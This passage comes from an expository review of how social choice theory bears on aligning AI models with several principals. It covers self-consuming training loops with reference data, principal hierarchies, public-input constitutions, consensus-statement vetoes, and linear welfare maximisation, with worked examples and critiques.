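Fixed real data in every round limit the collapse of a single-reward loop, and Zhao and colleagues derive the exact long-run result for large pools. If a share $\alpha$ of each training set comes from a reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, and curators' average $e^{\text{utility}}$ for an output is $Q(y)$, the loop approaches

$$p_*(y) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - (1-\alpha)\,Q(y)/c},$$

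where the constant $c$ is the average of $Q$ under $p_*$. Suppose the reference data contain two outputs equally often and one has a reward higher by 1. Without reference data, the other output disappears. With 10% reference data it keeps 8%, and with 50% it keeps 33%.

Zhao and colleagues' convergence proof for finite pools requires $(1-\alpha)K < 1$, which means more than 95% reference data for pools of twenty. For infinitely large pools, any positive share is enough if the reference data include the top-scoring outputs. The high threshold for finite pools probably results from the method of proof, and they leave open what happens below it.

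Real data also let the owner and the public avoid their impossibility theorem. Suppose both select from large pools, their selections feed back into training, and the developers add reference data once per round. Zhao and colleagues' formula then applies with $Q(y) = e^{r_O(y) + r_P(y)}$. Swapping the parties' rewards $r_O$ and $r_P$ changes nothing, the starting model doesn't affect the result, and every output in the reference data keeps at least $\alpha$ times its reference share. All three conditions hold if the reference data include both parties' favourites. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that human data shrink to a negligible share. However, whoever chooses the reference data gains influence over the result and may preserve outputs that neither party wants.

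Real data can also stabilise two models that learn from each other. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies pairs such as an image generator and a captioning model. Each trains on a mix of real data, ordinary outputs and outputs that people selected, and some of the outputs come from the other model. If the share of real data in both mixes is high enough, the pair approaches a single stable point. The proof assumes strongly convex training losses, which neural networks generally don't have, but the experiments suggest that the findings hold without this assumption.

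In that setting, increasing the share of human-selected data in one model's training set can lower that model's long-run reward. The selections change the first model's outputs, those outputs change the second model, and the second model's outputs enter the first model's training data. Giving groups with different preferences their own models therefore doesn't fully separate the groups if each model trains on the other's outputs.

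### Preferences that follow the model

All the loops so far assume fixed preferences, but people may come to like what a model often shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe each output by a list of features $\varphi(y)$ of length one and the users by a single list of preferences $w_t$. The reward is $\langle w_t, \varphi(y)\rangle$. After each round, preferences move towards the average features of the new model's outputs:

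$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[\varphi(y)].$$

Without real data, any output can become the permanent winner. If the model produces only that output and users' preferences match its features, neither changes again. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop approaches such a state if it starts nearby and no other output has the same features. They describe this as lock-in of an output with an initial advantage, but the theorem requires a large advantage. If the outputs' features are at right angles to one another, the winner must already have more than 87% of the probability, and preferences must already be close to its features.

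Each of these end states gives users the highest possible reward, because their preferences have adapted to the winner. We therefore can't tell from user satisfaction whether the loop served what people wanted at the start. The meaning of equal influence also becomes unclear, since the model partly creates the preferences it later follows.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, a starting preference for planes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and a starting preference for cats made cats dominate instead. These results are weak evidence about changing preferences, because the adaptation rate was only 0.01 and the starting preference already favored the class that came to dominate. Fixed preferences would have produced much the same result.

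When 90% of each training set came from real photographs, the classes stayed nearly equally common from both starting points. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data always leads to one stable combination of model and preferences. At the selection strength used in the experiments, their guarantee holds only if at most about one example in ten billion is synthetic, though the experiment remained stable with one in ten.

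They also propose an algorithm that chooses reference data to keep specified kinds of output above a minimum share at the lowest collection cost. In one test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8% of outputs. Reference data with equal amounts of all ten classes failed to achieve this at a cost of 41,000 per round and succeeded at 65,600, while the algorithm's mix succeeded at about 44,000. The algorithm takes the protected outputs and their minimum shares as given, so principals who disagree about either would still need a rule for choosing them.

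## Which condition do actual alignment procedures give up?

Developers already combine the wishes of several principals in various ways, and researchers have proposed more. Each procedure gives up at least one of the conditions in the theorems, and the cost falls on different people:

| Procedure | What it gives up | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and sometimes unanimity | People whose answer loses because of what else the developers sampled, and minorities with a lot at stake |
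| A ranked order of principals | The ban on dictators | Lower-ranked principals and everyone outside the order |
| Written principles chosen with public input | IIA, and a clear decision on disputed questions | People whose concerns are contested |
| A separate model for each person | A single result for everyone, and unanimity when one person's answers affect others | Third parties |
| Consensus statements chosen by majority-based voting | IIA | Minorities |
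| Consensus statements with minority vetoes | Independence from which statements are sampled | Majorities whose favourite a minority dislikes |
| Maximising total welfare | Reliance on rankings alone, and strategyproofness | People whose losses others' gains outweigh |

The reward model's failures follow from its link to the Borda count and from its shared parameters. The other entries need more explanation.

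### Ranked principals

The authority levels in OpenAI's Model Spec work much like a serial dictatorship. Ranking principals in a strict order satisfies unanimity, IIA and transitivity, but it makes the top principal a dictator in Arrow's sense.

How much this matters depends on what the higher principals leave open. A company that forbids help with weapons but has no rule about tone leaves tone to the developer, and a developer who doesn't mention it leaves it to the user. A serial dictatorship treats silence as indifference, but silence can also mean that nobody thought of the case. A developer who builds a homework tutor and forgets to forbid complete solutions probably still doesn't want them. The model has to guess what the developer wants, and its guess determines how much the user can decide.

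Anthropic's constitution for Claude ranks principals more loosely, since users keep some protections that operators (the businesses building on Claude) can't remove. Dividing authority by subject avoids a single dictator, but it introduces Sen's conflict between rights and unanimity because two principals each have the final say on something. Third parties can't give Claude instructions, so how well the constitution protects them depends on how well Anthropic and Claude judge their interests.

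### Principles chosen with public input

In constitutional AI, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, people write a list of principles and a language model uses some of them to judge pairs of answers. The developers then train a reward model on those judgments. They can write the principles themselves or ask the public.

Procedures that ask the public to submit statements need a way to choose among them. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the deliberation platforms Polis and Remesh favour statements with high approval in every cluster of users. This protects minorities that form a cluster, but it can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

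Suppose a platform ranks statements by their lowest approval rate in any cluster. Of 100 participants, 70 approve statement S and 60 approve statement T. If one cluster has 60 people, who all approve S, and the other has 40, of whom 10 do, S scores 25%. T ranks first if 60% of each cluster approve it. But the clusters come from people's votes on all the statements. If the other statements on the list were different, the same people might form two clusters of 50, each with 35 supporters of S and 30 of T. S would then win by 70% to 60%, although nobody had changed their mind about S or T.

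A platform of this kind also leaves out principles that divide the clusters. The model will still face questions about those subjects, so whoever interprets the remaining principles will decide how it answers them.

### Consensus statements

The Habermas Machine instead looks for one statement that a whole group can support. A language model generates 16 candidates, a second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the Schulze method, a voting rule based on pairwise majorities, picks one. Four runs produce four statements. The participants then rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks the final winner.

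Chooi and colleagues object that this method can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. Suppose the language model produces 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If 51% of participants prefer the insult to the neutral statements, the insult wins. This can happen because the Schulze method is resistant to exact clones, so 99 versions of a neutral statement count for no more than one. The 99-to-1 ratio is the only sign that the insult is a fringe statement, and resistance to clones removes it, though the same property seemed desirable for reward models.

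One proposal gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with a share $t$ of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer a set of other statements with a total probability of more than $1 - t + \varepsilon$, where the probabilities come from the language model that generates the statements and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Suppose the model generates an insult with a probability of 1%. With no tolerance, any group with more than 1% of the participants can block the insult if all its members prefer every other statement.

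Some statement always survives these vetoes if $\varepsilon$ is positive. Let the $n$ participants take turns striking out their least favourite remaining statements, each up to a total probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/n$. Statements with a total probability of $\varepsilon$ remain. Suppose a group with share $t$ could block one of them. Its members prefer everything in their blocking set to that statement, so none of them struck out anything in the set. The set therefore contains at most what the others struck out plus what remained, which is

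$$(1-t)(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \;\le\; 1 - t + \varepsilon.$$

This is too little to block the statement. ∎

Chooi and colleagues' method finds such a statement using a number of sampled statements and participant questions that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, regardless of population size. They prove that no method can do substantially better. In tests with preferences simulated by a language model, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would block.

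The veto makes the result depend on the statement generator. In the example with nine principals, five rank A over B over C, and four rank B over C over A. If the generator produces each answer a third of the time, the four can block A, because they prefer two thirds of the statements to it. But if A makes up more than four ninths of the statements, the five can block B. Whoever controls the generator can therefore decide which side gets to block the other's first choice. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that participants must find the distribution broadly acceptable.

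### Maximising welfare through a model's impact

These procedures mostly combine rankings, approvals or instructions. Wojtowicz and colleagues start from numerical utilities and show that, under certain assumptions, maximising total welfare is a linear problem.

They assume that the model faces a known mix of questions, each with two options, and that people's utilities are linear in known features. For question $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the first option's features minus the second's. A person with preference weights $\theta_n$ gains $\theta_n \cdot \alpha_z$ from the first option instead of the second. If the model picks the first option with probability $p_z$, that person's average gain compared with a coin toss is

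$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi, \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big].$$

The vector $\psi$ is the model's impact. It has one number per feature and determines everyone's welfare, however many parameters the model has. Total welfare is linear in $\psi$, and the possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides, so linear programming can find the impact with the highest total welfare.

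A developer still has to turn the chosen impact into a model. If the model has its own weights $\theta$ and chooses by the logistic formula $p_z = \sigma(\theta \cdot \alpha_z)$, it can't set each probability separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can nevertheless produce every impact inside the set and come arbitrarily close to those on the edge. To see why, take a target impact $v$ inside the set and choose $\theta$ to maximise

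$$v \cdot \theta - \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1 + e^{\theta \cdot \alpha_z}) - \tfrac12\, \theta \cdot \alpha_z\big].$$

The derivative is $v$ minus the model's impact, so at the maximum the two are equal. A maximum exists because, for any target inside the set, the subtracted term eventually outgrows $v \cdot \theta$ in every direction that affects the model's choices. ∎

For example, suppose a model faces two equally common questions: whether to give a detailed answer, and whether to use plain language. Principal 1 gains 4 from detail, while principal 2 loses 2. Both gain 1 from plain language. Every protocol below always uses plain language, but they differ on detail:

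| Protocol | Detailed answers | Welfare of principal 1 | Welfare of principal 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Highest total with nobody below 0 | 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Random dictatorship | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The welfare floor in the second row is another linear condition, so the problem stays linear. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a floor works like extra weight for the people it protects. Here it doubles principal 2's weight. Principal 2's loss, now doubled to 4, cancels the gain of 4, so the model can mix detailed and short answers.

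This approach replaces the rankings in Arrow's theorem with utilities that can be added up across people. Total welfare then gives a transitive ranking of impacts that respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares any two impacts using only people's welfare under those two. The approach avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses these numerical utilities, while linearity makes the calculation manageable. Someone still has to justify the common scale and the weights.

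Strategyproofness also fails. If principal 2 claims to lose 5 from detail when the true loss is 2, the model that maximises the reported total never gives detailed answers, and principal 2's true welfare rises from −0.25 to 0.75. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a majority vote on each question is strategyproof, so principal 2 would gain nothing by exaggerating. But voting question by question can make everyone worse off, as the median did in the example with jokes, emoji and slang.

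### How the protocols compare on people's choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these protocols to four sets of human judgments. They fitted each person's preference weights to that person's choices, then calculated how much of the best possible total welfare an equal-chance random dictatorship would lose. They also checked how well a fitted linear model predicts choices it hasn't seen:

| Judgments | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Unseen choices predicted correctly |
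|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Who should get donated food | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss was smallest where the average majority was largest. The same figures would apply to an idealised reward model if the developers used its probabilities directly and everyone labelled every question equally often and without error.

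The trolley figure is the least reliable. A coin toss would predict half the choices correctly, with a log loss of 0.693. The fitted model's log loss was 1.005, and higher is worse. Errors in the fitted preferences can look like disagreement between people, so part of the 41.8% may be measurement error.

One study compared protocols for chatbot answers across 2,387 annotators. The model with the highest total welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. A welfare floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of annotators whose floors were hard to meet.

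"Welfare" in these data mostly means agreement with a judge's opinion. The judges who compared kidney patients weren't the patients themselves, so a protocol could protect every judge from harm and still treat some patients badly.

### Four views of what the theorems mean

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that social choice theory should guide the choice of a rule. They expect this to make AI systems fairer, better informed and more widely accepted than ad hoc methods would. The theory can help by showing which failures each rule allows, though a critic could object that it doesn't say which rule to choose. In the paper's 23-voter example, three rules produce three different winners, so anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the votes also chooses the winner. This is a good reason to fix the rule in advance.

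Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mission Impossible* that universal moral alignment is the wrong goal. In their model, each group considers an action either acceptable or unacceptable, and a universally aligned system takes only actions that every group accepts. They claim such a system is impossible if two groups disagree about some action and the system must take actions that at least one group accepts.

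The impossibility doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. Two groups may disagree about whether a chatbot should write a satire of a religion, while both accept a neutral account of the controversy. A chatbot that always gives the neutral account meets the assumptions and satisfies both groups. The impossibility requires the further premise that in some situation no action is acceptable to everyone, and with that premise it is true by definition.

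Habib and colleagues also consider degrees of acceptance. Suppose each of $N$ groups rates its favourite action 1 and the others' favourites $\varepsilon$, and requires an average rating of at least $\tau$. An equal mix of the favourites disappoints every group if

$$N > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\tau-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.5$, three groups are enough. But the assumptions exclude compromises that would satisfy everyone, such as one that all three groups rate 0.6. Still, some situations probably have no acceptable compromise, such as when one group thinks it wrong to help with an abortion and another thinks it wrong to refuse. It makes sense to test how models behave in these situations, as Habib and colleagues recommend, even without a theorem.

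LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a question of governance. Misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, from people's inability to see what a system does, or from conflicts over whose interests count. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices. LaCroix also wants affected people to be able to contest the answer.

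But institutions must also aggregate preferences. A board votes, a regulator puts some interests above others, and a public consultation has to weigh its submissions. The impossibility theorems apply to these bodies too, if they meet the premises. Governance adds the chance to notice a bad result and change it. LaCroix's further claim, that measuring misalignment is impossible in principle for sufficiently complex objectives, seems too strong, because we can count how often a reward model reverses a unanimous preference without a complete account of what people value.

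Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong thing to aggregate. Annotators often judge whether an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness, rather than say what they want for themselves. If most annotators don't recognise a form of discrimination, following the majority will teach the model to overlook it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes give more weight to the people most affected by a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it.

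This is a convincing objection to equal weighting for such judgments. But people also disagree about who is affected and who is well informed, so selecting the annotators becomes part of the aggregation. Where the parties can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that the parties would hypothetically accept. Nobody can observe a hypothetical agreement, though, so this gives considerable power to whoever predicts it.

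### Does "no perfect rule" mean "no acceptable rule"?

An impossibility theorem doesn't show how much harm violating a condition causes. For example, the Borda count's violation of IIA may matter little when nothing important depends on the answer.

A rule could also be unacceptable for reasons that Arrow's theorem doesn't cover. A reward model that occasionally reverses unanimous preferences might be tolerable for writing style but not for medical advice. Whether a rule is acceptable depends on how often it fails, how much harm the failures do, and what the alternative is. A developer who refuses to aggregate still releases a model with some behaviour, so the alternative is usually another imperfect rule, often the developer's own judgment.

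### Are the worst cases typical?

Most impossibility proofs use a specially constructed profile of rankings, which might hardly ever occur. Xia's smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the probabilities and each principal's ranking is then drawn at random, applies both to Condorcet cycles and to the conflict between treating principals alike, treating answers alike and always choosing a single winner.

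With two answers, this conflict arises only when the vote is exactly tied. If each person is equally likely to prefer either answer, the chance of a tie is 8% with 100 people and 0.8% with 10,000. If each person has a 60% chance of preferring the first answer, the chance of a tie is 1% with 100 people and less than one in ten billion with 1,000.

For three or more answers, Xia proves that suitable rules violate equal treatment with a probability that tends to zero as the number of people, $n$, grows. How fast it falls depends on how ties are broken. Under common scoring rules, breaking ties by alphabetical order or by one fixed voter's ranking can leave a failure rate of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Xia instead breaks ties with the most popular ranking among those whose number of supporters no other ranking matches. When the adversary can make all rankings equally likely, the failure rate is then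 at most of order $n^{-m!/4}$ for $m$ answers. With four answers, this bound falls by a factor of 64 each time the number of people doubles.

Some impossibilities therefore hardly matter for large groups. But Xia leaves smoothed versions of Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to future work. The random variation must also be independent from person to person, which it may not be if one news story changes many people's rankings at once.

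The rarity of cycles does not justify a reward model that follows the Borda count, the rule developers actually use, because that rule can also fail in typical profiles. Suppose 90% of a large population divides in the same proportions as the nine principals, and the other 10% have random rankings. A majority of 55% prefers A to B, and there is no cycle, so Xia's theorem implies that cycles become exponentially rare as we draw more people. Majority rule would almost always produce a proper ranking. Yet the Borda count puts B first, and drawing more people makes this result more certain. Removing C would still switch the winner to A.

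*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that requiring guarantees for every case can rule out methods that work well on realistic data. It also argues that methods that seem safe can fail when the data change or people start to act strategically. Evidence about typical profiles therefore needs regular updating.

### Do agreed procedures or separate models remove the conflict?

Some proposals avoid the search for one shared ranking by asking people to agree on a procedure. LaCroix points out that even with an agreed procedure, a model can still learn the wrong objective and people may still be unable to check its behaviour. People can also carry their original disagreement into the choice of procedure. In the 23-voter example, supporters of each option would favour the method under which it wins. Agreement is easier if people choose the procedure before they know which side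 they will be on, or if it will settle many questions and everyone expects to win some of them.

Separate models work well when each person cares only about their own answers. Someone who likes short answers and someone who likes long ones can both have what they want. This assumption avoids the theorems by restricting preferences, because nobody ranks the answers that other people receive.

The conflict returns when a model's answers affect people other than its user. Suppose each of 1,000 people has an assistant that sends persuasive messages on their behalf. Each person gains 1 from their own assistant's messages and loses 0.002 from every other person's. Each person therefore loses about 2 in total, so all 1,000 would prefer that no assistant sent such messages. But anyone who stopped alone would give up 1 and still suffer from everyone else's messages. Giving each person their favourite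 assistant therefore violates unanimity.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept separate systems where a system's effects on others are small, but want shared norms where those effects are large. Shared norms again require one decision for everybody. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, but the developers might give copyright holders a veto. The copyright holders would then become principals too, and would still have to settle with the users whether the veto covers a parody or a short quotation.
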